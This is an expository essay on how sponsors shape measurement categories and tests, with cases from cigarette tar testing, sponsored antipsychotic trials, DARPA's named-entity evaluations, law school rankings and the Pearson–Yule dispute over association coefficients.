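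Each company had a point. If a test has to resemble actual smoking, the machine test failed badly for Barclay and, to a lesser degree, for Philip Morris's own ventilated brands. The companies continued the dispute at ISO meetings in France, Turkey and China. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would develop a new method for channel-ventilated cigarettes that left the readings of conventional ones unchanged. Philip Morris also agreed to stop litigating over Barclay. No smokers or health agencies were party to the agreement, and for most of the market it left in place the gap between machine readings and what smokers inhaled.

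The test method mattered even more once governments set limits. In 1990 the European Community capped tar at 15 milligrams per cigarette. A Philip Morris executive described the company's preparations in a 1993 memo. Testing procedures differed between countries, so a team covering 23 markets spent three years harmonising them. The new ISO method gave readings about 1 milligram lower for cigarettes near the limit, and Marlboro's measured tar fell from about 15.5 milligrams to about 14.5. "No product change ever took place," he wrote. He presented harmonisation as a strategy for meeting the limit, which is unusually direct evidence of purpose. Harmonisation also had legitimate uses, since a product shouldn't have a different tar figure in every country.

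Baker, a BAT scientist, defended the standards in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*. He was answering Bialous and Yach, whose article in *Tobacco Control* had used the company documents to argue that the industry effectively set ISO's tobacco standards. He accused them of relying on "a few highly selective quotations" and rejected their claim that the industry had developed the method unilaterally. An employee who tells his managers that the industry controls a committee may also be exaggerating his own usefulness. The memo on the 15-milligram limit is harder to dismiss, because it gives a purpose, a procedure and a before-and-after reading.

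The FTC, a government regulator, chose nearly the same puff without needing ISO's endorsement. Ventilated filters became common mainly after 1967, so the method was a better guide when the FTC adopted it than it later became. The industry's influence is therefore clearer in the method's continued use after cigarettes changed than in the original choice of 35 millilitres.

### What regulators did with the readings

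British Columbia, and then Canada's federal government, required cigarette companies to report yields from a second, more intense test as well as the standard one. In the Canadian test, the machine takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds with the ventilation holes blocked, so it draws 110 millilitres a minute instead of the standard test's 35. The test changed with the sponsor, as we would expect from the weak claim about sponsors. In 2018 ISO published its own intense standard with the same puff volume, duration and interval.

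The intense test doesn't reproduce human smoking either. Some people take small puffs and leave most of the holes open, and no single setting can represent all smokers. When a group advising the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed legal limits on toxic substances in smoke, it expressed each substance per milligram of nicotine, partly to reduce the effect of how hard the machine puffs. But *Mandated lowering of toxicants in cigarette smoke*, which describes the proposal, reports that the puffing regime still changed the results, probably because it alters the burning temperature and the flow of air. The group accepted that a standard for regulating products needn't describe everything in the smoke. That is a reasonable use of a machine test, as long as nobody reads the result as a smoker's dose.

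Other regulators kept the machine and restricted what companies could claim from its results. The European Union banned "light" and "mild" from packs in 2003 but kept using the ISO method for its legal limits, including a lower tar ceiling of 10 milligrams. In 2008 the FTC withdrew the guidance that had allowed companies to advertise yields from its method, and a 2009 US law restricted "light", "mild" and "low" on packs and in advertising. These measures addressed the misleading claims, but the European ceiling still gives companies a reason to design filters that produce low readings on the machine.

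### How rival drugs can each win

Unlike the cigarette test, a drug trial has a comparator, the alternative against which researchers judge the drug. A company launching a new antipsychotic may have to choose among several rivals already on the market, and the dose it chooses for the rival drug can matter as much as the dose of its own.

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics directly. Drug companies had paid for all or part of 33 of them, and 30 of those 33 qualified for a blinded rating. Two physicians who didn't know who had funded each trial read the abstracts, with the drug names replaced by "Drug A" and "Drug B" and the doses removed, and rated which drug each abstract favoured. They agreed on the winner every time, and it was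 the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Among the 21 abstracts that had passed peer review, the sponsor's drug won 19.

Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid. The trials must have differed in their patients, doses or outcomes measured, unless the contradiction came from chance or selective reporting. Two of the researchers reviewing the trials, who knew which company had sponsored each one, read the full reports for features that might have helped the sponsor's drug.

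| Decision | What Heres and colleagues found | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Highest dose of the rival | Some trials allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, although studies in the mid-1990s had found the best range to be 4–8 mg | More side effects without more benefit |
| Cap on the rival's dose | Several trials stopped olanzapine at 15 mg and so excluded the more effective 20 mg | Less benefit from olanzapine |
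| Speed of dose increases | Some drugs had to be raised in steps while the other could start near its full dose | A slower start, which counts heavily in a short trial |
| Earlier treatment | Reports seldom stated whether they excluded people whom the older drug had already failed to help | The newer drug faces a weakened rival |
| Choice of outcome | A trial could focus on weight gain, with a rival already known to cause it | A predictable win on one outcome |

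Trials from risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 milligrams of the drug a day, or less in older patients, while competitors' trials consistently used higher doses. A competitor could defend its range by citing risperidone's package insert, which permitted higher doses. Psychiatrists were also still debating the right dose when the earliest trials began. This argument is also about similarity, because the fair dose is the one that resembles good practice, which was changing at the time.

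The rule for scoring patients who drop out can also reverse a result. Suppose ten patients take drug A and ten take drug B. Five of those on A finish the trial and improve by 30 points, while the other five leave early with no improvement. All ten on B finish and improve by 20 points. An "observed cases" analysis counts only the patients who finished, so A looks better, by 30 points to 20. A "last observation carried forward" analysis includes the dropouts at their last recorded score, which lowers A's average to 15 and makes B look better. Both methods were in common use. Heres and colleagues found that some reports presented whichever analysis favoured the sponsor's drug. One emphasised the observed cases after the other analysis showed no significant difference.

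Some trials test only whether a new drug is unacceptably worse than a rival, so their designers have to define "unacceptably". In two of the reports, the designers accepted a new drug if it seemed to keep just over 60% of the rival's effect. If the rival lowers a symptom score by 20 points, the new drug passes when the low end of its plausible range is above 12. A drug with an estimated effect of 15 points and a range of 12.5 to 17.5 would pass, but it would fail if the designers had required 80% of the rival's effect, or 16 points. Heres and colleagues considered 60% hardly acceptable and called for experts to agree on how to set such thresholds.

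They described most of the suspect features as subtle, saw no sign that the sponsors had meant to mislead, and stressed that only repeating a trial without the suspect feature could show whether it had changed the result. Company trials often had better randomisation, data management and auditing than the independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group.

Later evidence supports the concern about doses in at least one case. Heres and colleagues had criticised trials that gave patients an average of less than 400 milligrams of clozapine a day. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants, found clozapine superior to risperidone at doses above 400 milligrams. The pooled results also replaced the circular ranking in Heres and colleagues' title with a consistent order, olanzapine ahead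 of risperidone and risperidone ahead of quetiapine. Pooling can average out rival sponsors' choices when both sides have run plenty of trials, but it cannot correct a bias that all the trials share.

Disputes over doses also arise in publicly funded trials. The US National Institutes of Health funded CATIE, a large trial of antipsychotics in which olanzapine performed relatively well. According to MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*, some critics attributed this to olanzapine's higher dose. Patients on olanzapine took an average of 20.1 milligrams, which clinicians generally consider equivalent to 160 milligrams of ziprasidone, but patients on ziprasidone averaged only 112.8 milligrams. If olanzapine's manufacturer had paid for the trial, this difference would have looked like evidence of sponsor influence.

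Thresholds outside drug trials raise the same difficulty. In the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the epidemiologist David Michaels recalls that in 2002 West Virginia set a safe level for a DuPont chemical in drinking water on the recommendation of a consulting firm DuPont had hired. The level was 150 parts per billion, 150 times the company's internal limit. This gap is stronger evidence against the firm than the later fall in federal guideline levels, because researchers had learned more about the chemical by the time those levels fell.

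### The funding effect across medicine

A funding effect is a statistical association between who paid for a study and what it found or concluded. The main summary for medicine is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), in which Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

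The review reports its findings as risk ratios, which divide how often something happens in one group by how often it happens in another. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favour a product, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies do.

| Comparison of sponsored with other studies | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
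| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | 13 |

The efficacy result is the best supported. Lundh and colleagues rated its evidence as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The figure for harms is compatible with a large effect in either direction. They published a journal version in 2018, but its searches also ended in 2015.

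The review also compared the studies on a standard risk-of-bias checklist, which includes whether the researchers assigned patients at random, concealed the next assignment, followed patients to the end and reported all the outcomes. Sponsored studies did no worse on any of these, and they did better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that an industry bias exists that the standard checklist cannot explain.

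That conclusion goes a little beyond what the comparison shows. The checklist covers how carefully a trial answers its question, and a trial with perfect randomisation can still give the rival drug at a poor dose. Similarly, the auditor in the unemployment example could confirm every entry without judging the rule. But we would also expect equally good checklist scores if the companies simply had better drugs.

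More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favourable results for the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Highly cited trials are a poor sample for estimating how often drugs succeed, since doctors have more reason to cite trials of treatments that work. The gap between the two groups is more informative than either percentage, although it may partly arise because companies share the cost of their riskier trials.

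### Do companies simply test better drugs?

Drug companies have an innocent explanation for at least part of the funding effect. A late-stage trial costs tens of millions of dollars, so a company has good reason to drop weak drugs early and pay for trials it expects to succeed. Publicly funded researchers may test treatments that are less likely to work. Sponsored drugs would then succeed more often even if every trial were fair.

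This explanation raises an ethical problem. Under what researchers call the uncertainty principle, a patient should enter a randomised trial only if there is substantial doubt about which treatment is better for them. That is hard to reconcile with a sponsor being able to predict the winner nine times out of ten. The explanation also can't account for rival companies each finding their own drug superior when they compare the same two drugs.

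*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that tested the same combination of drugs under different funders. Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the data, a drug's reported advantage over the other treatments in a trial was 49% larger when its manufacturer was involved, at 0.52 standard deviations rather than 0.35, a unit that allows comparison between trials using different scales.

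Because this comparison uses the same drugs on both sides, a company's skill at choosing good drugs cannot explain the difference. Timing could explain it if companies ran their trials early and the first results were unusually lucky, but Oostrom found similar results after allowing for the time since a drug's approval. She also found that the innocent explanation is partly true, because companies do test more effective drugs, but they also choose weaker comparators. Simple comparisons of sponsored and independent trials, including most of those behind the Cochrane figures, therefore mix several effects.

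Regulators prescribe some outcomes and comparisons, which limits what sponsors can do to win approval. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, recommends testing a new antidepressant against both a placebo and the current standard treatment. But many comparisons of rival drugs take place after approval, when marketing is a common purpose. Merck ran a trial of its painkiller Vioxx to show that the drug caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an outcome on which Merck expected it to do well. Oostrom's comparison found the 49% difference even with a consistent set of standard outcomes, so prescribing outcomes would not have removed it, though the choice of outcomes may well add to the effect elsewhere.

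Her results give less support to the suspicion that companies rig trial designs. Trials comparing the same two drugs were similar in length, dose, size and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness, whoever funded them, and adjusting for those features barely changed the difference in results. Most of the difference arose because companies were more likely to publish a trial when their drug had done well, and adding unpublished trials to the data shrank it considerably. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, although other rules and habits changed around the same time.

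This doesn't contradict Heres and colleagues as much as it seems to. Individual trials can have a badly chosen dose even if sponsored and independent trials have similar doses on average. Oostrom could also test only the design features recorded in her data, so she may have missed differences in how quickly doses were increased or whether trials excluded patients for whom earlier treatment had failed. But anyone who attributes most of the funding effect in psychiatry to test design now has to explain why the recorded features account for so little of it. Withholding an unwelcome trial affects the overall result more than what is tested, and it doesn't change the design of the published trials.

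The 49% figure doesn't include the effect of the choice of comparator, because Oostrom held the drugs constant to calculate it. Registering trials does little to change that choice. A company can register a trial against a weak rival drug, run it carefully and publish every result, and doctors will still not know how the company's drug compares with the best alternative.

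## Why categories outlive the body that commissioned them

Categories often last after their first sponsor has lost interest or closed down. A company that wants doctors to compare its new drug with older ones, for example, has reason to reuse the rating scale and comparator from earlier trials, even if it would not have chosen them. The US government held its last Message Understanding Conference, a contest for software that reads news reports, in 1998, but programmers still download tools that sort names into the classes the contest used. Old categories persist because a new definition would make past figures hard to compare with present ones, other people have built tools, training and law on the old classes, and the people a measure covers have rearranged their work around it.

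### What a new definition does to old figures

In the invented survey of 100 adults, switching from the narrow rule to the broad one, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work, would raise the unemployment rate from 6.25% to 10% even though nobody had lost a job. Statisticians can remove the jump by recalculating earlier years, but only if the interviewers kept the necessary records. Otherwise, statisticians have to pay to run both versions side by side for a while. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics did this for about eighteen months before it redesigned its household survey in 1994. The redesign tightened the definition of "discouraged worker", someone who wants a job but has given up looking, as a national commission had recommended in 1979.

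An imperfect rule can still track change well. Suppose two of the 90 workers lose their jobs and start looking for new ones. The narrow rate rises to 8 in 96, or 8.3%, and the broad rate to 12%, so both go up by about two points. A government that mainly wants to know whether unemployment is rising can reasonably keep its existing rule.

The narrow rule fails when the change happens among the people it leaves out. If the same two workers give up looking straight away, the narrow rate barely moves, to 6 in 94, or 6.4%, while the broad rate again reaches 12%. Users of the narrow series would see a long, consistent and misleading record, and they would lose more by abandoning it as it grew longer.

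### Classifications as infrastructure

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star described the second mechanism in *Sorting Things Out*. One of their main cases was the International Classification of Diseases, which grew out of an 1890s list of causes of death. They report that the early list had about 200 entries because no more would fit on the census sheets of the time. Doctors, insurers and health ministries later relied on the classification for death certificates, bills and international comparisons, so each revision meant changing many forms and habits.

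Bowker and Star treat a classification scheme as infrastructure, like a sewer or a railway gauge. Voinea (2026), in *The Measure Is the Arena*, summarizes the idea, which Star had developed earlier with Karen Ruhleder. People learn an infrastructure when they join a group, stop noticing it while it works, and notice it again when it breaks down. A new coder learns the existing disease codes in training and seldom hears about the alternatives. Law can fix a scheme even more firmly. Once the European Union had based its tar limit on measurements from the ISO smoking machine, changing how the machine puffed would also have changed which cigarettes were legal.

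Voinea also asks who has the authority to revise or retire a measure. This matters once the sponsor is gone, because a category with many users and nobody in charge may become harder to change. Many measures never become locked in this way. Voinea expects a measure to resist lock-in if it has little effect on rewards, if people revise it often or dispute it openly, or if they treat it as secondary to judgment. The article is conceptual and illustrates these predictions with cases but does not test them.

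### How law schools adapted to a ranking

The best-known study of the third mechanism, reactivity, concerns American law schools. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking them annually in 1990. For much of the period, its formula gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to the selectivity of admissions, 20% to graduates' employment and 15% to resources. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder published their first major article on the rankings' effects in 2007 and a book, *Engines of Anxiety*, in 2016.

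They relied mainly on interviews with deans, other administrators, teachers and students, and had done more than 200 by the time of the book. In a conversation published as Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder (2021), *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, Espeland explains that the rankings were still fairly new when the study began, so people who had worked at a school for a long time could describe it before and after the rankings. Several schools admired the project but refused to take part.

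Law schools changed their admissions because the *U.S. News* formula included the median score on the LSAT, their entrance test. They gave the test more weight and moved scholarship money from students in need to applicants with high scores. Some steered applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes, whose students *U.S. News* did not then count. For example, if a class of five has scores of 150, 154, 158, 162 and 166, its median is 158. Moving the two lowest scorers to the part-time programme raises the median to 162 without changing who the school teaches.

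Schools also spent money on glossy brochures for the academics who filled in the reputation survey, and on careers staff to track down graduates and record their jobs. They changed their reporting too. Where any job counted as employment, a school could include graduates working in shops or restaurants, and some schools hired their own graduates briefly around the date of the count. Sauder recalls administrators who knew colleagues who had lost their jobs because their numbers were too low.

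Espeland and Sauder attributed these changes to commensuration and self-fulfilling prophecy. Under commensuration, a school that trained lawyers for public service faced the same formula as one that supplied corporate firms. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a school might slip a few places for no good reason, lose some strong applicants as a result, and have a lower median score the next year, which would seem to justify the drop.

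The interviews are good evidence of why administrators acted, and their accounts agree closely with the incentives in the formula. The interviews are weaker evidence of how large the changes were across all law schools, particularly since some schools refused to take part and tuition and the market for lawyers were also changing. But the study explains well why the rankings persisted. Deans tried to resist, but they couldn't stop applicants from using the ranking to choose a school, and those choices fed into the next year's figures. Universities began asking candidates for dean how they would handle the rankings. Sauder suspects that newer deans, who never knew the job without rankings, question them less.

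### The common task method

US government research on language technology illustrates the first two mechanisms and, to some extent, the third. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, criticised work on machine translation and speech recognition for glamour and deceit, and most of the funding stopped. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) argues that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

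Wayne's approach became known as the common task method. The organisers define a task and give every participant the same sample data with the correct answers marked. They hold back a second set for the test. On a fixed date each team runs its system on the held-back data, and one program scores all the outputs against the same answer key. The teams then meet to discuss the results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the method's modern descendant as a combination of a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric and a public leaderboard. It credits DARPA with the authority and money to make the method normal in AI research.

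*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes the original aim as giving government funders a more accurate way to judge what they were getting for their grants. An impressive demonstration may work only on examples its makers chose, but a score on unseen data is harder to rig. Scores also let a manager rank contractors without understanding their methods, and point to improvement when the budget came up for renewal. The Army engineers had adopted cost-benefit analysis under similar pressure from skeptical outsiders.

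The categories enter through the answer key. Most of these language tasks used two measures, precision and recall, which *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) explains in terms of two kinds of error. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that it finds. The F-measure, usually their harmonic mean, combines them into one score.

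A news item used in planning one contest reports that Bridgestone Sports Co. said on Friday that it had set up a joint venture in Taiwan to make golf clubs for Japan. The answer key contains four items: the company, the day and the two places. Suppose a system finds the company and both places, misses "Friday" and also marks "golf clubs". Three of its four answers are right and it has found three of the four items, so its F-measure is 0.75. If the organisers had also counted goods, all four answers would be right and the system would have found four of five items, for an F-measure of 0.89. The software would be the same, but the first key would give researchers a reason to remove its ability to recognise goods.

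The method spread far beyond DARPA's contractors. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. Church, who had helped to lead this change, later wrote that he and his colleagues had only wanted some room for experimental work, but "now there is no longer much room for anything else".

Supporters credited the DARPA evaluations with better performance and useful engineering. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, reports these claims but notes that the laboratory tests rested on very strong assumptions. The improvement was in "task performance, as defined by appropriate effectiveness measures", which is narrower than a general improvement in handling language. Even so, fixed tasks let researchers discard ideas that didn't work, which is hard when every group tests its own system on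 its own examples.

### Which names counted

The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) began in 1987 with naval messages and moved on to news reports about terrorism and business. Systems had to fill in templates with details such as the partners and products of a joint venture. By the fifth conference, teams were spending a lot of time encoding facts about one subject. In December 1993, government officials and contractors of ARPA (now DARPA) met in San Diego to plan the sixth. Grishman's *Whither Written Language Evaluation?* reports on the meeting.

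The planners wanted to assess progress, especially in ARPA's own Tipster programme, and to guide research. They also hoped to interest potential users, attract more research groups and reduce the work of taking part. They proposed seven tests. In one, called named entity recognition, systems would mark the names of companies, other organisations, people, locations and products, along with dates, times and sums of money. Grishman gives two reasons for the test: the previous contest had shown that recognising such names was essential for understanding business news, and it could have practical value "in tracking people and organizations" in large volumes of text.

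The first reason concerns the subject matter and the second a use, and neither is entirely independent of the sponsor. Company names matter so much in business news because it is about companies, and the planners chose to use business news. They took the articles from American newspapers and wire services, a large collection of which was already available from earlier government evaluations. Grishman acknowledges that judgment was involved, and calls any choice of tests for a system's internal steps a "bet on the path of technical development".

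The types in the 1995 contest were person, organisation, location, date, time, money and percentage. Products were no longer a type, and companies now counted as organisations. Product names can be hard to delimit, since "Boeing 747" contains a company's name, and a sponsor interested in tracking people and organisations also had less need for them. Most systems scored above 90% on the names, so the test quickly gave researchers and managers a success to cite.

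The Automatic Content Extraction programme (ACE) followed, and NIST, the US standards agency, ran its evaluations until 2008. ACE split places into natural locations, facilities such as airports, and "geo-political entities", meaning places with a population and a government. By 2004 it had added types for vehicles and weapons. Its official aim was to extract content from text so that software could classify, filter and select documents, which would suit a library as well as an intelligence service. The types suggest more clearly whom the programme was meant to serve, since few libraries would need a category for weapons.

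Other groups then adopted the types. In 2003 two researchers at the University of Antwerp organised a shared task for CoNLL, an academic conference on language learning. They mostly followed the MUC conventions for people, organisations and locations, and put all other names into a "miscellaneous" class. OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text that DARPA helped fund, has 18 types, including ACE's facilities and geo-political entities.

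| Type | MUC plan, 1993 | MUC, 1995 | ACE, 2004 | CoNLL, 2003 | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organisation | Yes, companies separate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Places | One type | One type | Three types | One type | Three types |
| Products | Yes | No | No | Only as "miscellaneous" | Yes |
| Vehicles and weapons | No | No | Two types | Only as "miscellaneous" | Within products |
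| Dates and money | Yes | Yes | Outside the entity types | No | Yes |

Popular software still uses these lists. Stanford University's name recogniser includes a model with the seven types from the 1995 contest, and the standard English models of spaCy, a free programming library, use the OntoNotes labels. A business that installs spaCy to sort its customers' letters gets a type for geo-political entities even if it doesn't need one.

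The categories that survived are only partial evidence of the sponsors' influence. People, organisations and places appear in every column, and almost anyone who searches the news wants to find them, which is enough to explain why they persist. The weapon type fits the sponsors' needs most closely, but the general-purpose tools did not adopt it as a separate type, which suggests that users drop what they have no use for. The geo-political entity type is harder to judge. It suits an agency that follows foreign governments, but it also solves a linguistic problem, because "France" is a place in "she lives in France" and a political actor in "France signed the treaty".

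The burden falls most clearly on people who need types that no early sponsor wanted. Biologists who wanted to find the names of genes and proteins had to annotate their own collections. This burden has shrunk because a modern language model can look for any type that a user describes. But anyone who wants to compare a new system's score with twenty years of earlier scores still needs the old labels.

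### Concentration on a few datasets

Koch and colleagues measured how far machine learning as a whole had settled on a few datasets. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked research papers to the datasets and tasks in them. For each task, such as recognising faces, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if the papers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if papers use five datasets 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 times, the coefficient is 0.60 after a correction for the small number of datasets.

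That was also the median across tasks in 2020. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after allowing for the size and age of each research community. Researchers kept creating datasets, but others used the new ones less. In half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of the papers that used a dataset borrowed it from another task. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their systems on data made for that task.

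Twelve institutions introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in the study's analysis of institutions. These were universities and companies that made the data but did not necessarily sponsor it. The study also examined funding for face recognition datasets. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight leading datasets, and those four accounted for about a third of the uses.

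The trend was weaker in language research, where the median share of borrowed datasets was 27.4%. Koch and colleagues suggest that the language research community may be larger and more coherent, or that text may be cheaper to collect and label. The second explanation fits the idea that cost keeps people using old categories, but the study could not test it.

Some concentration is healthy, because researchers need to work on the same benchmark for a while to learn whether it is any good, and a rich institution that pays for a large dataset saves poorer ones the expense. Concentration does harm when the shared data limit which ideas can succeed. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by Koch and David Peterson that other methods faded after about 2014 partly because benchmarks suited deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with more computing power and data. An obvious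 alternative explanation is that deep learning performed better, although that performance was also measured on the benchmarks.

These figures date from before chatbots changed how researchers test AI, and they should not be used to describe the field in 2026. Meta closed Papers With Code in 2025, which makes the count difficult to repeat. More recent counts cover much smaller fields. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), which covers research on education data, found 172 datasets in 204 papers, and 116 of them (67.4%) had already appeared elsewhere. Two prize-winning datasets each appeared in six papers and another in only one, so official approval did not guarantee reuse. *LAND* (2026), which covers brain-inspired computing, found that researchers cited about 14 datasets for every new one released. Neither result shows whether concentration across machine learning has risen or fallen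 since 2020.

### Changing or dropping a category

Withdrawing a dataset does not necessarily end its use. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes one that was taken down in June 2019 after independent researchers and the *Financial Times* drew attention to it. People could still download copies, and scientists kept publishing papers that used them.

Changing the tools works better. For decades students practised on a set of Boston house prices from 1978 that included a variable calculated from the proportion of Black residents in each area. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) calls the data deprecated, meaning that they remain public but should be used only to check old results and study bias. The maintainers of scikit-learn, a popular programming library, removed their built-in copy in 2022, so beginners no longer come across it by default. Replacements also do better when they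 fit the existing tools. Some researchers thought MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was too easy and overused, so they introduced Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes. They kept the image size, the number of classes and the split between training and test data, so anyone could switch by changing a file.

The law schools' employment figure took much more effort to revise. After years when almost any job could count, *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, tightened their rules. According to a news article about Espeland and Sauder's book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one at a law firm. Sauder described "a continual game" in which each improvement led people to find new ways round the measure. *U.S. News* also gave less credit for jobs that schools paid for themselves, which discouraged schools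 from hiring their own graduates to improve the figure.

That rule also affected jobs it was not aimed at. Yale Law School paid for fellowships that let graduates work for public-interest organisations, and it complained that the ranking treated these graduates almost as if they were unemployed. In 2021 Espeland had seen no sign of meaningful disruption to the rankings. In November 2022 Yale, which had always been ranked first, stopped supplying data. Harvard did so the same day, and more than a dozen other schools followed. Within two months *U.S. News* agreed to give full credit for such fellowships and to reduce the weight of reputation. It kept ranking the schools that had withdrawn, using figures the American Bar Association required them to publish.

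## How to show that a sponsor, and not the subject matter, fixed a category

A category can suit a sponsor who had nothing to do with choosing it. The experts may have wanted it for their own reasons, or the subject matter may have allowed few alternatives. Philip Morris's memo on harmonising tar tests recorded the company's purpose, but few sponsors leave such frank records.

Sociologists and historians have argued about this problem through the case of a dispute in British statistics that began in 1900. Karl Pearson, a mathematician at University College London, and his former assistant Udny Yule proposed different ways to measure how closely two yes-or-no traits, such as vaccination and recovery from smallpox, go together. Pearson was a leading advocate of eugenics, which sought to improve a population by influencing who has children. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that this commitment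 led Pearson to favour his own measure. MacKenzie's account is an interest explanation, which explains a scientific choice by the goals of the people or bodies behind it.

### Three measures of the same table

In an invented epidemic, 100 people catch smallpox, 50 of them vaccinated.

| | Recovered | Died | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | a = 40 | b = 10 | 50 |
| Unvaccinated | c = 20 | d = 30 | 50 |
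| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

80% of the vaccinated recover, compared with 40% of the unvaccinated. A coefficient of association expresses this as a single number, which is 0 if vaccination makes no difference and 1 if the link is perfect.

Yule's Q compares the products of the two diagonals:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) = (1,200 − 200) / (1,200 + 200) = 0.71

Phi divides the same difference by the square root of the four marginal totals multiplied together:

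φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] = 1,000 / √(50 × 50 × 60 × 40) = 0.41

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated after scoring each trait as 1 or 0.

Pearson's measure, now called the tetrachoric correlation, treats the table as a crude record of two hidden quantities that vary by degrees. A patient dies, on this view, when their resistance falls below some level. If the two quantities together follow a normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, a statistician can work out what correlation between them would produce these four counts. The full calculation was laborious in 1900, but a cosine formula approximates it:

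r ≈ cos[π / (1 + √(ad/bc))] = cos[π / (1 + √6)] = 0.61

| Measure | Value | When it reaches 1 | What its user accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.71 | When b or c is zero, for instance if no vaccinated patient dies | The proportions vaccinated and recovering should not affect the strength of the link |
| Phi | 0.41 | Only when b and c are both zero | Both traits really are yes-or-no, and the proportions matter |
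| Tetrachoric | 0.61 | When b or c is zero | Hidden quantities exist and jointly follow a normal distribution |

All three calculations are correct. But if a health board paid for a vaccine only when the association exceeded 0.5, it would pay for this one if it used Q or the tetrachoric correlation, but not if it used phi.

The measures also react differently to a vaccination campaign. Suppose four times as many of the patients are vaccinated and the recovery rates stay the same, so the top row becomes 160 and 40. Q is still 0.71, but phi falls to 0.36 and the full tetrachoric calculation gives about 0.58. Yule thought Q's stability was a strong reason to use it for such data, since the number of vaccinated people depended on how actively the authorities enforced the vaccination laws. Phi measures how well vaccination predicts recovery among these particular patients, which does depend on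 the proportion vaccinated.

### What Pearson and Yule disagreed about

Yule published Q, a measure of association, in 1900, and Pearson's paper on the tetrachoric correlation followed soon afterwards. Pearson at first praised Q's "extreme elegance and simplicity". In 1911 David Heron, a member of Pearson's staff, attacked Q and phi in Pearson's journal *Biometrika*, partly because they gave different answers from the tetrachoric correlation. Yule replied in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes* (1912) that, by that reasoning, the arithmetic mean would be invalid because it differs from the geometric mean.

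Yule objected mainly to the hidden quantities that Pearson's tetrachoric coefficient assumed. Pearson had applied it to smallpox data in 1900, labelling the rows "Degree of effective vaccination" and the columns "Strength to resist small-pox when incurred". Yule answered that people who die of smallpox are "all equally dead". Four counts could not confirm that the hidden quantities followed a normal distribution, and a statistician could describe the link between vaccination and recovery without them.

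Hidden quantities are more plausible for eye colour, which depends on the amount of pigment. Pearson had sorted eyes into eight shades and then divided the scale once, between light and dark. If his assumption held, moving the dividing line should have barely changed the coefficient. Yule tried four combinations of dividing lines for fathers and sons and got values from 0.28 to 0.58. Pearson had reported 0.55. When Yule instead treated the eight shades as equal steps and calculated an ordinary correlation, a method he admitted "sounds rash", he got 0.39. Across all four pairings of parent and child, he put the average at about a third, compared with about a half for Pearson.

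Pearson's approach had some merit. Where a trait really varies by degrees, phi depends partly on where somebody draws the line, and Pearson was trying to remove that arbitrary element. Yule's own figures for the eye colour of brothers show that moving the line changed phi even more than the tetrachoric, relative to each measure's average. But the tetrachoric still wasn't very stable, though stability was supposed to be its advantage.

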